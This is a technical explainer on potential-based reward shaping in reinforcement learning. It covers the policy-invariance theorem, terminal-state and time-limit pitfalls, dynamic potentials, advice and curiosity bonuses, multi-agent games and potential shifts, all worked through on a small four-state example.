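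This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. When γ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, so Q − Φ is the optimal Q-function of the shaped problem.

Because the identity holds for every policy, shaping also preserves near-optimal ones. This matters more in practice than preserving the optimum, since a learner rarely finds the exact optimum in finite training. A policy falls short of the best possible value by the same amount under the shaped reward as under the objective reward. On the line, the route that goes right, left and then right three times returns 0.66, and the direct route returns 0.81. With shaping they return 3.66 and 3.81, so the shortfall is still 0.15.

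Shaping does, however, change the ratios between returns. The longer route earns 81 per cent of the best objective return but 96 per cent of the best shaped return. A designer who stops training once the agent reaches 95 per cent of the best return would accept that route using the shaped return but reject it using the objective return. The designer should therefore judge the trained agent by the objective reward.

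The theorem also applies to adding a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends, so this leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Adding c is the same as giving every state the potential −c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, for example, subtracting 0.1 from each reward is the same as giving every state a potential of 1.

### Why any other bonus fails somewhere

In the necessity half, Ng and colleagues claimed only that any other transformation may yield suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment. A bonus that isn't potential-based may still be harmless in a particular task. On the four-state line, a bonus of 0.1 for each step to the right isn't potential-based, but the agent still does best by walking straight to s4.

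If the designer keeps the bonus of 0.1 but lowers the reward for entering s4 from 1 to 0.3, an agent in s3 gets 0.4 for finishing and about 0.47 for turning back and shuttling, so it never finishes. With Φ equal to minus the distance, the agent would still do best to collect the reward at s4, whether it were 0.3 or 0.001. Even if the potential pointed the wrong way, with Φ equal to plus the distance, every route from s1 would lose the same 3 in shaping reward, so the route to s4 would still be best, though the agent might take longer to learn it.

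Proving necessity requires finding a task of this kind for every F that is not potential-based. The following argument assumes discounting and at least two actions.

Suppose first that F depends on the action as well as on the two states. Then, for some states s and s′, two actions that could take the agent from s to s′ earn different shaping rewards. We can construct an environment in which both actions do lead to s′ and nothing the agent does elsewhere matters. We can also make the objective reward higher for the action with the smaller shaping reward, by less than the difference between the two shaping rewards. That action is then best under the objective, but adding F makes the other action best.

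Now suppose F depends only on the two states. Pick any state z, and let C(s) be the discounted total of shaping reward for jumping from s straight to z and staying there forever. Try −C as the potential. If F(s, s′) = C(s) − γC(s′) for every pair of states, then F is potential-based after all. If it is not, there must be some pair for which

F(s, s′) + γC(s′) ≠ C(s)

The left side is the shaping reward for going from s to s′ and then to z, and the right side is the shaping reward for going directly from s to z. Both routes start at s and end at z, but the agent earns different amounts on them, so the bonuses do not cancel.

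What remains is to build an environment where the agent must choose between these routes. In s, one action leads to z and another to s′. From s′ every action leads to z, and the agent never leaves z. Say the detour through s′ earns 2 more in shaping reward than the direct route. Set the objective reward to 1 for the direct move and to 0 for everything else. The direct route is then better by 1 under the objective, while the detour is better by 1 under the shaped reward. Every policy that is optimal with shaping takes the detour, so none of them is optimal without it. If the direct route earns more shaping reward, the designer of the counterexample puts the objective reward on the detour instead. (When s′ is the same state as s, or s is the same as z, the agent repeats the detour forever, and a small enough objective reward produces the same reversal.)

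This construction lets the agent jump from any state to z. Few real environments allow that. A robot in a building, for example, can't teleport between rooms. A designer usually knows this, and that knowledge might make more kinds of bonus safe.

Jenner and colleagues showed that knowing something about the environment often doesn't let the designer safely add any other kind of reward. They suppose that the designer has a list of the moves that might be possible and knows that all others are impossible. The list meets their condition if, whenever the agent might move from one state to either of two others, a different action could lead to each, so that the agent might be able to choose between them. If the list meets this condition and γ is below 1, potential-based shaping with a bounded potential is still the only added reward that preserves the optimal policies in every environment consistent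 with the list and for every objective reward. Their example is a grid world in which the designer knows that the agent moves one square at a time but not where the walls are or how noisy the movement is.

The four-state line also meets the condition, even though the designer knows exactly where each action leads. The designer has not fixed the objective reward, and that was enough for the bonus of 0.1 to fail when the reward at s4 dropped to 0.3.

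A designer who knows both the transitions and the objective reward has more freedom to change the reward without changing the best behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, characterised all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies, and these go beyond potential-based shaping. But using these other changes requires knowing a good deal about which behaviour is optimal, and a designer who knows that has little need for a learning agent. In practice, the designer chooses between a bonus whose form guarantees that the optimal policies are preserved and one that has to be checked again whenever the task changes.

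Jenner and colleagues' framework also gives a quick test for a proposed bonus. If two routes of two moves each start in the same state and end in the same state, but their total discounted bonuses differ, the bonus is not potential-based. On the four-state line, an agent in s2 can return to s2 by going right and then left, or left and then right. A bonus b for each step to the right gives b on the first route and 0.9b on the second, so it is not potential-based. With Φ equal to minus the distance, both routes give 0.38. Passing the test everywhere proves that a bonus is potential-based only if any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves that lead to a common state. The line does not have this property, because an agent that moves right from s3 enters s4 and cannot leave, so it cannot reach a state in common with an agent that moves left.

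### The optimal values as a potential

The theorem permits any potential, including a useless one. To see which potentials are useful, suppose the designer already knew the optimal value V(s) of every state and used it as Φ. The expected shaped reward for taking action a in state s would be

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q and V are the optimal values under the objective reward. For the best action this is zero, and for any other it is negative.

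On the four-state line the potentials would be 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0. Adding the objective reward to the shaping reward gives:

| State | Shaped reward for "right" | Shaped reward for "left" |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081 |
| s2 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 |
| s3 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 |

Every step along the best path earns a reward of zero, and every other step earns a negative reward immediately. The agent no longer has to trace a distant reward back to the moves that led to it. An agent that compared only the next reward for each action would go straight to s4. The value of every state under the optimal policy is also zero, which is why Klassen remarks that this choice would make learning easy.

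A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train the agent. Klassen draws the practical lesson that a good potential approximates those values. The approximation must be more accurate when the actions are closer in value. If the estimate is off by at most ε in any state, it can make the one-step agent choose wrongly only where two actions differ in value by 2γε or less. On the line, the smallest difference is 0.081, in s1, so any estimate within 0.045 of the true values would do.

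Cruder potentials can also work. The negative of the distance to the goal is −3 in s1, where the optimal value is 0.81, yet the one-step agent still acts perfectly with it. Moving toward the goal earns the agent a shaped reward of 1.2 rather than 0.3 in s1, 1.1 rather than −0.7 in s2, and 2 rather than −0.8 in s3. This agent only needs the potential to rank neighbouring states in the right order. In a maze, straight-line distance would often get that order wrong, and a one-step agent might enter a dead end near the goal and stay there. An agent that learns long-run values can still find the way out, because the theorem guarantees that the way out has the highest return.

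### The same effect from different starting values

Potential-based shaping doesn't change how policies rank, so it can only help while the agent is still learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for an agent that learns a table of Q-values, the shaping rewards have the same effect as starting the table with different values.

Wiewiora compared two Q-learning agents with the same learning rate α. One starts with a table of values and receives shaping rewards based on Φ. The other starts with the same table, but with Φ(s) added to every entry in the row for state s, and receives no shaping rewards. Wiewiora proved by induction that if both agents go through the same experiences, their entries change by the same amounts throughout learning.

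At the start, the unshaped agent's table is higher by Φ(s) in each row. Assume this is still true at some later point, and write Q for the shaped agent's current table. When the two agents take action a in state s, receive r and land in s′, the shaped agent changes its entry by α times

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

and the unshaped agent changes its entry by α times

r + γ max_b [Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

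Φ(s′) is the same for every action b, so moving it outside the maximum makes the two expressions identical. Both entries therefore change by the same amount, and the tables still differ by Φ(s).

On the line, suppose α is 1, Φ is minus the distance, and the shaped agent's entries all start at 0. Its first step to the right from s1 raises the entry for that move from 0 to 1.2. The unshaped agent starts with −3 in the same entry and updates it to 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8, also a rise of 1.2.

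Equal updates lead to equal behaviour only if the agents choose actions by the differences between Q-values, not by their absolute size. Wiewiora calls a policy that does this advantage-based. Nearly all the usual policies qualify, including the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest value; the ε-greedy policy, which does the same except for an occasional random move; and the softmax policy, whose action probabilities grow exponentially with the Q-values. A policy that picked actions in proportion to their Q-values would not qualify. With values of 1 and 2, it would choose the better action two times in three, but with 11 and 12, only about half the time.

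With an advantage-based policy, two agents with the same history have the same probabilities for their next action. The assumption of equal experiences then holds, because two agents that start alike and get the same random outcomes will keep having the same experiences. Wiewiora proved the result for Q-learning and reports that it extends to related algorithms such as Sarsa, which updates towards the value of the action it actually takes next. It also extends to versions that spread each update over recently visited states.

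For a table of Q-values and a fixed potential, shaping is equivalent to following the standard textbook advice to put hints in the agent's starting estimates. Wiewiora concludes that a designer working with a discrete set of states should set the starting values and leave the rewards alone. He also warns that a badly chosen potential can slow learning, just as badly chosen starting values do.

Wiewiora's advice is less clear-cut for continuous states, where the agent can't keep a separate entry for every state. The designer may use any function of the state as a potential, including one that depends on details the agent's representation leaves out. He thought shaping might still offer something extra in this case, and left the analysis to future work.

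The two agents learn the same things and act the same way, so an observer of their behaviour could not tell that they receive different rewards. When they walk from s1 to s4, the unshaped agent receives an undiscounted total of 1, and the shaped agent receives 1 + 1.2 + 1.1 + 1 = 4.3, more than four times as much.

### The grid worlds of 1999

Ng and colleagues tested potentials built from rough guesses about the optimal values. Klassen describes two sets of experiments, both without discounting.

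In the basic grid world, the agent starts in one corner of a square grid and has to reach the opposite corner. It can try to move north, south, east or west. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends the agent in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the optimal value of a square is minus the expected number of steps to the goal.

To estimate that number, Ng and colleagues reasoned that an attempt to move towards the goal usually makes about 0.8 squares of progress. They therefore took the number of squares to the goal, counted along rows and columns, and divided it by 0.8:

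Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8

Φ₀ is close to the ideal potential. A step that brings the agent one square closer to the goal raises Φ₀ by 1.25, and a step away lowers it by 1.25. In the middle of the grid, an attempt to move towards the goal therefore has an expected shaped reward of −1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 0, while an attempt to move away has −1 − 0.8 × 1.25 = −2. Using the true optimal values as the potential would also make the expected immediate reward zero for good moves and negative for bad ones.

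Ng and colleagues also ran the experiment with half of this potential, 0.5Φ₀, which underestimates the remaining distance. By the same arithmetic, a good attempt then averages −0.5 and a bad one −1.5. The average reward is again negative for every step, but the better move still earns 1 more on average as soon as it is made, whereas without shaping every step earns −1.

The other grid world had a sequence of subgoals. The agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to a final square, which makes five subgoals in all. The state recorded which flags the agent already had. For this task the potential used progress through the sequence instead of distance:

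Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

Here n is the number of subgoals the agent has achieved and t is an estimate of the number of steps the task needs. The 0.5 comes from assuming that the agent is halfway to its next subgoal. The potential is −0.9t at the start, −0.7t after one flag and −0.5t after two. Ng and colleagues compared this potential with a more finely tuned estimate, Φ₁, and with no shaping at all.

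Without discounting, Φ₀ gives no shaping reward for moving about between flags and 0.2t for picking one up. A designer might have tried the same bonus for each subgoal without any theory. It is safe because the state records which flags the agent has picked up, so the agent can't go back to a state without the first flag and earn that bonus again. The soccer robot, by contrast, could earn its bonus repeatedly by touching the ball again.

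Klassen takes the experiments as evidence that thinking in terms of potentials helps designers find useful shaping rewards. The experiments used small grids, and Ng and colleagues knew where the goal was, how likely a move was to succeed and the order of the flags, so they could estimate the optimal values reasonably well.

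## Conditions under which potential-based shaping is safe

In the 1999 grid-world experiments, each task had one goal, the potential stayed fixed and a single agent learned. In many later uses of shaping, an episode may end in several ways or run out of time, the potential may change during training, or several agents may learn together.

Bahrpeyma gives a current statement of the conditions for the guarantee. In a task that never ends, the potentials must stay within fixed bounds. In a task that ends, the potential of the final state must not depend on the agent's actions, so designers usually set it to zero. If the potentials change during learning, each shaping reward must use the potential that each state had when the agent was there.

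### States that end an episode

The total shaping reward over N moves is γᴺΦ(x_N) − Φ(x₀). The first term vanishes if the task never ends, but it remains if the episode stops after N moves. The agent's actions then determine the final state x_N and how soon the agent reaches it. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) identified the remaining term as the reason potential-based shaping can change the best policy in episodic tasks.

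Suppose the four-state line has an exit at s1 that ends the episode and gives no reward. The designer again uses minus the distance to s4 as the potential, but wrongly gives the exit a potential of 1.5. An agent that leaves at once gets 0.9 × 1.5 + 3 = 4.35, while an agent that walks to s4 gets 3.81, as before. With an exit potential of zero, leaving returns 3, which is correctly 0.81 less than walking to s4. Any exit potential above 0.9 makes leaving the best policy.

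Shaping can cause trouble even with only one terminal state. If s4 is the line's only exit and its potential is −2, walking to s4 returns 0.81 − 0.729 × 2 + 3, or about 2.35, which is less than the 3 an agent gets by never finishing.

Grześ's example has two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for entering them from a state with potential 0 are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the final state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99.

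Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the last move. This doesn't solve the problem, because the leftover term is then γᴺ⁻¹Φ(x_{N−1}), which still depends on the state from which the agent finished. Setting the final potential to zero does solve it, because the shaping reward on the last move then cancels any gains or losses from earlier changes in potential. This correction can still mislead an agent early in learning, because it gives an immediate shaping reward of 3 at the exit, compared with 1.2 for a step towards the goal.

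The one exception is that, without discounting, all final states may share any constant potential, provided that every policy under consideration reaches one of them. For example, the formula for the four-flag task gives a potential of 0.1t once the agent has achieved all five subgoals, which is harmless because the task has no discounting and only one ending. A designer who added a discount factor or a second ending would have to change that value to zero. Potentials that a program learns from data need the same care, since nothing in the learning process makes them zero at the end.

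The leftover term is useful for R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of its environment and plans as if any insufficiently explored state led to the highest possible value. Its plans end at these "unknown" states, which therefore act as final states. If their potentials are all zero, shaping has no effect on where R-max explores. Grześ showed that the designer can give unknown states any potentials of zero or more without losing the optimism that makes R-max explore. Giving the more promising unknown states higher potentials then directs R-max towards them. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov had required potentials that never underestimate the true values, a stricter condition that Grześ traced to an extra term in their derivation.

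### Time limits and the discount factor

Programmers often stop an episode after a fixed number of moves. If the learner ignores everything after the cut-off, any state the episode stops in is a final state.

Suppose the designer gives s1, s2 and s3 potentials of 1, 2 and 3, correctly gives s4 a potential of zero, and stops every episode after four moves. An agent that walks straight to s4 gets a return of 0.81 − 1 = −0.19. An agent that goes right, right, left and right ends the episode in s3. If s3 keeps its potential of 3, this agent gets 0.9⁴ × 3 − 1, or about 0.97, without reaching s4. If the designer counts the potential as zero at the cut-off, the agent gets −1, and reaching s4 is best again. s3 can keep its potential of 3 in episodes that pass through it without ending there.

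Other learners treat the time limit as an interruption and add the estimated value of the state they were in at that point. Setting the potential to zero there is wrong for these learners, because the shaped estimate is already lower by the state's potential, and the shaping reward offsets this only if the potential keeps its ordinary value. Planning programs that search a limited number of moves ahead are another special case, because a non-zero potential at the search limit can stand in for rewards beyond it. Grześ notes that Eck and colleagues proved policy invariance for this use only in the limit of increasing search depth.

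Leaving out the factor γ is an easy mistake to make, since Φ(s′) − Φ(s) looks like a natural measure of progress. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, stress that γ must be the same discount factor the agent uses in its updates. The effect of omitting it is clearest after rewriting the bonus:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracket is correct shaping. The last term is an extra reward, on every move, for being somewhere with a high potential.

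With potentials of 1, 2, 3 and 0 on the line and no time limit, an agent that walks to s4 under the faulty version gets a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × (1 − 3) = 0.28, while one that walks to s3 and then shuttles between s3 and s2 gets about 1.47. Each move in the loop earns 0.2 or 0.3 more than it would with γ in place, depending on whether the agent enters the state with potential 2 or 3. With γ in place, finishing is better than shuttling, with a return of −0.19 compared with −1.

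### Potentials that change during learning

A designer may have no good potential at the start and want a program to improve one as the agent learns, for example by using the agent's own value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee can survive such changes if the shaping reward takes this form:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrived in s′. The amount added when the agent enters a state equals the amount subtracted when it leaves, so the terms cancel as before. Only −Φ(x₀, t₀) remains, which is the negative of the starting state's initial potential.

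Suppose s2 has a potential of −2 when the agent arrives from s1, and a program raises it to −1 before the agent moves on. The next shaping reward must still subtract −2. If it subtracts −1, the agent loses 0.9 of return because it was in s2 when the potential changed, and another route might avoid the loss.

Devlin and Kudenko tested shaping with constantly changing potentials in a maze where the shortest route took 41 moves. The agent received −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. Whenever it entered a state, the program drew a new random potential for that state between 0 and 50. In another version, the program drew the potential between 0 and the state's distance from the goal, which tended to reward moving away from the goal. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, agents learned the shortest route in both versions, though more slowly than without shaping. This contradicted an earlier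 view that the potential must settle before the agent's learning can.

The experiment is a demanding test because its random potentials contain no useful guidance, but a mild one because each state's potential had the same average throughout training. An agent with a Q-table updates different actions in a state at different times. If the potential drifts, the entries for those actions may reflect different potentials, and their order can be wrong until the agent tries the actions again.

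Because of the same effect, Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values holds only while the potentials stay the same. Suppose the potential of s2 rises from −2 to 0, and the agent, with a learning rate of 1, then steps right from s1. The shaped agent's Q-value for that move becomes 1.8 higher than it would have been without the rise, while its Q-value for "left" does not change. An unshaped agent whose initial Q-values were based on the old potentials makes no such adjustment, so the two agents may choose differently from then on. Devlin and Kudenko conclude that no initial Q-values can reproduce the effect of later changes in potential. Under the usual conditions for convergence, both agents still reach an optimal policy when they learn alone.

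Many current systems also store past moves in a replay buffer and learn from each one repeatedly. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored shaping rewards. If a program keeps the old potential for the state the agent left but uses a new one for the state it entered, the shaping rewards no longer cancel. Recalculating both with the current potential gives the agent ordinary fixed shaping until the potential next changes. The agent's learning target then changes with every revision, and the theorem does not establish whether the agent learns well when this happens.

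Bahrpeyma is also more cautious than Devlin and Kudenko about potentials that depend on the agent's value estimates or policy. If a potential changes on a fixed schedule, only the time has to be added to the state, but if it depends on the agent's estimates, the agent's whole memory has to be added. A guarantee for the problem with this larger state doesn't establish that the agent will find an optimal policy for the original problem.

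### Advice about actions

People often find it easier to recommend an action than to rate a state. In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to pairs of states and actions:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The bonuses still cancel along the way, but the values now shift by an amount that depends on the action: Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). This can reverse the agent's preferences.

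In s2, the optimal values are 0.9 for "right" and 0.729 for "left". A designer who wants to recommend "right" might give it a potential of 1 and "left" a potential of 0. The agent then learns shaped values of −0.1 for "right" and 0.729 for "left", so it goes left despite the correct advice. To prevent this, the agent must add the potential back when choosing an action, picking the one with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a), which restores the values of 0.9 and 0.729.

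Even so, a designer may struggle to express advice as a potential. Ignoring discounting, if moving right has a potential of 1 in every state, an agent that keeps moving right gets a shaping reward of 1 − 1 = 0 for each move, so the advice disappears. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way to automatically convert any bonus the designer writes into a potential in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015).

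Call the designer's bonus R†. While the agent learns its ordinary Q-values, it also learns a second value function Φ, using −R† as the reward. Once Φ settles, it satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The shaping reward therefore equals the designer's bonus on average, although it has the form of a difference in potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent need only add back the initial value of Φ, so no correction is needed if Φ starts at zero.

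In one test of converting a bonus to potential-based form, an agent had to cross a grid of 400 squares from one corner to the opposite one, with a bonus for moving right or down. An agent that received the plain bonus did worse over time because it found a loop that kept earning the bonus. The agent with the converted bonus learned faster than one with no bonus. The method also beat several alternatives at balancing a pole on a moving cart.

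The two claims are in tension, however. If the converted bonus equals the plain one on average once Φ has settled, the agent is in effect learning from R + R†. The plain bonus can change which policy is best, so the converted one should be able to as well.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. Adding back the starting potential is correct only for the agent's very first action. At any later time t, the shaped values differ from the objective values by the current potential, Φ_t(s, a), which is no longer zero.

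To test this, Behboudian and colleagues used a grid of four squares and an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. Agents that added back the current potential learned the shortest route, but agents using the original method did not, even with more exploration at the start. The 2015 experiments had used only helpful advice, so they could not have revealed the problem.

With the corrected method, however, good advice slowed learning on the same grid. Positive advice makes Φ more and more negative as the agent learns. Suppose the potential of a recommended action was −0.2 when the agent last updated its value and is −1 now. The shaping at that update raised the estimate by about 0.2, but the correction now subtracts 1, so the agent avoids the recommended action.

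Behboudian and colleagues therefore left the reward alone. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns Q from the objective reward and Φ from −R†, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Since −Φ estimates the value of following the advice, this favours the recommended actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. The agent is then an ordinary learner and can converge to an optimal policy whatever the advice was. PIES sped up learning with good advice on the 400-square grid and the pole-balancing task, and it found the shortest route in the four-square grid despite bad advice.

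The choice of C matters a lot. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues set C to 50 for the good adviser and 5 for the bad one because those values performed best. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't tune C this way in advance. PIES also isn't reward shaping in Bahrpeyma's terms, because it changes how the agent chooses actions, not its rewards.

### Bonuses for novelty and curiosity

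A novelty bonus gives an agent extra reward for reaching states it has seldom visited, and a curiosity bonus gives it extra reward for events it failed to predict. Both depend on the agent's history, since the tenth visit to a room is less novel than the first, so a fixed potential on states can't reproduce them. They can also change the best policy by making exploration more rewarding than the task.

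*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents PBIM, a method for converting intrinsic-motivation bonuses into potential-based form. The potential at each step is minus the discounted total of the bonuses still to come. The difference between successive potentials therefore equals the original bonus at every step except the last. At the last step, a special final potential subtracts all the bonuses the agent has earned, adjusted for discounting.

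Suppose an episode has three moves with curiosity bonuses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 0.9. Their discounted total is 0.932. To cancel it on the third move, where rewards count for only 0.81, the program must subtract 0.932/0.81, or about 1.15. Generalized Reward Matching, a later method from the same group, lets the designer spread the repayments over the episode. For instance, the agent might repay each bonus one move later:

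| Move | Original bonus | Repaid at the end (PBIM) | Repaid one move later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.95 | −0.33 |
| Discounted total | 0.932 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the third bonus is also subtracted from the agent's reward on the third move, because the episode ends there. Any schedule works if every bonus is subtracted in full by the end of the episode and none is subtracted before the agent receives it. The methods also require that the bonus for a move not depend on the agent's later actions, and the guarantees cover only tasks that end.

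Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM in Cliff Walking, a grid task, and DoorKey, where the agent must find a key and open a door. PBIM prevented agents from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training.

However, if an agent can predict that its novelty bonus will later be fully subtracted, it gains nothing overall from seeking novelty, which may matter in long tasks where rewards are rare. According to Bahrpeyma, these corrections did no better than unshaped exploration in one such task, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Another of the group's methods, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), kept the benefit of curiosity there.

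ADOPS lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does and adjusts it only where it would change the order of good and bad actions. The agent estimates future objective reward and future bonuses separately. If an action's estimated objective reward is lower than the current policy's, ADOPS caps the action's combined value just below the policy's. If the estimate is at least as high as the policy's, ADOPS raises the action's combined value to match the policy's whenever it is lower. For example, if the policy's combined value is 2, a bad action worth 2.6 with its bonus would drop to just under 2, and a good one worth 1.7 would rise to 2.

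This works without episodes, but the cancellation then depends on the agent's estimates rather than holding by arithmetic. If those estimates wrongly rate a good action as bad, the program keeps that action's value low. The formal guarantee assumes that training ends with the agent following only stable policies.

Bahrpeyma also describes a result by Lidayan and colleagues for potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. If such a potential has an upper limit and never falls during training, the agent's objective return eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best possible, though the result doesn't specify how long this takes. One such potential is the number of different rooms an agent has entered. In a building with 20 rooms, it can rise only 20 times, so the bonuses for new rooms must run out.

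### Several agents learning together

When several agents learn in the same environment, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. Researchers therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

Devlin and Kudenko extended the single-agent proofs to multiple agents in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011). Lu, Schwartz and Givigi independently proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2011) that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, even if each agent has its own potential. If the others keep their policies, shaping lowers all of an agent's values in a given state by the same amount, so an agent with no reason to change its policy before shaping still has none. Lu and colleagues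 also proved the converse, that any other kind of shaping reward may change the equilibria of some game.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single agent. In a Markov decision process, all optimal policies have the same value, but a game can have good and bad equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents learn.

In their 2012 paper, Devlin and Kudenko tested potential-based shaping in a game for two agents. The first agent begins by choosing between a safe outcome worth 5 and a risky stage, in which the agents get 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't. Playing safe and matching are both equilibria, but ending up with −10 isn't. Without shaping, the agents learned to enter the risky stage and match less than a tenth of the time. With random potentials that kept changing, they did so more often, because the extra rewards changed how they explored. They never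 settled on the −10 outcome, even when its potential was always far higher than those of the other states.

The improvement in this game was luck, since random potentials contain no information about which equilibrium is better. Shaping could equally lead agents to a worse one.

The result also fails if the designer forgets to set the potential of final states to zero. Grześ analysed almost the same game with each episode ending after two moves. If the −10 state is final and has a large potential, mismatching becomes a new equilibrium. Without discounting, a potential above 20 is enough, because the −10 outcome is then worth more than 10 to both agents and neither gains by matching the other.

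## Learning speed and errors during training under potential-based shaping

Meeting every condition for safe potential-based shaping guarantees only that the ranking of policies stays the same. It doesn't guarantee, as people often assume, that the agent will learn faster or do no harm while it learns. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, distinguish whether an agent learns the right policy from whether it learns it sooner, and prove only that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, add that an unchanged best policy doesn't keep the agent out of dangerous states during training.

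### Rewards for standing still

The theorem concerns the discounted total of the shaping rewards over a whole episode. A learner, however, adjusts its behaviour after each move or short run of moves, so the size and sign of each shaping reward matter too. Every shaping reward has two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term measures progress. The agent receives the other term, the per-step term, whether or not it makes progress. Since γ − 1 is negative, a negative potential makes the per-step term positive. The agent then receives a small reward from this term on every move, even when it bumps into a wall, and the reward is larger when the agent is further from the goal.

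This can trap a learner on the four-state line. The greedy agent learned the unshaped task in three episodes, starting from a table of zeros with a learning rate of 1. In this example, the same agent starts the same way but receives shaping with Φ equal to minus the distance to s4, divided by 3, so the potentials are −1, −2/3, −1/3 and 0.

If the agent's first choice in s1 is "left", it stays put and earns 0.1. The entry for "left" is now higher than the entry for "right", which is still zero, so the agent chooses "left" forever. If it first goes right and then tries "left" in s2, that entry becomes −0.233 + 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.13, and the agent moves back and forth between s1 and s2 forever. The same thing happens if it tries "left" first in s3. It reaches s4 only if its first choice is "right" in all three states, which has a probability of 1 in 8.

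The theorem still holds here, because walking straight to s4 still returns 0.81 more than staying put, but the agent never learns that walking there is better. Occasional random moves would eventually get it unstuck, but it didn't need them without shaping.

### Shifting every potential by a constant

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the designer adds the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. This doesn't change which policy is best or which states the potential favours, but it changes the per-step term. On the line, adding 1 gives potentials of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, while s4 stays at 0. The agent's rewards, including the objective reward of 1 at s4, are then:

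| Move | Φ = −distance/3 | Φ = 1 − distance/3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Left" in s1, staying put | 0.1 | 0 |
| s1 to s2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| s2 to s3 | 0.367 | 0.267 |
| s2 back to s1 | −0.233 | −0.333 |
| s3 back to s2 | −0.267 | −0.367 |
| s3 to s4 | 1.333 | 0.333 |

With the shifted potential, every step towards the goal earns a positive reward and no other move does. The same agent now always reaches s4. It takes 6 moves on average in the first episode and walks straight there from the second episode on. Without shaping, it took 12 moves on average in the first episode and didn't walk straight there until the fourth.

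Müller and Kudenko derive a rule for choosing the shift. Suppose every entry in the table starts at Q₀. The first update raises an entry if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and lowers it if the reward is below that. If an ordinary move has an objective reward of r, the designer should therefore shift the potential so that each move earns an extra

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

which means adding b/(γ − 1) to each non-terminal potential. The first update then raises an entry exactly when the original shaping reward is positive. The choice of shift matters because shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to changing the starting Q-values, and starting values determine which actions the agent tries again.

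They tested the rule on a grid where only the goal gave a reward, using Q-learning agents with starting values of −1, 0 and 1. The potential was based on the true distance to the goal, but for each starting value, only the matching shift led the agents to the best route within 250,000 steps.

The shift has a drawback at the end of an episode, because final states must keep a potential of zero. On the line, the reward for entering s4 falls from 1.333 to 0.333. In a second grid experiment, each move gave a reward of −1 and γ was 0.95, so with starting values of zero the rule requires adding −20 to each potential. Ending an episode anywhere then earns a shaping reward of about 20. With this shift, some agents learned very quickly, but others kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time.

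With neural networks, the results followed the same general pattern, although a network has no single starting value to match. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, each step gives a reward of -1. The most reliable agents used b = 1, which cancels that penalty. In Cart Pole, where each step of balancing a pole gives a reward of 1, shifts with b at or below zero sped up learning, while those with b above zero ruined it.

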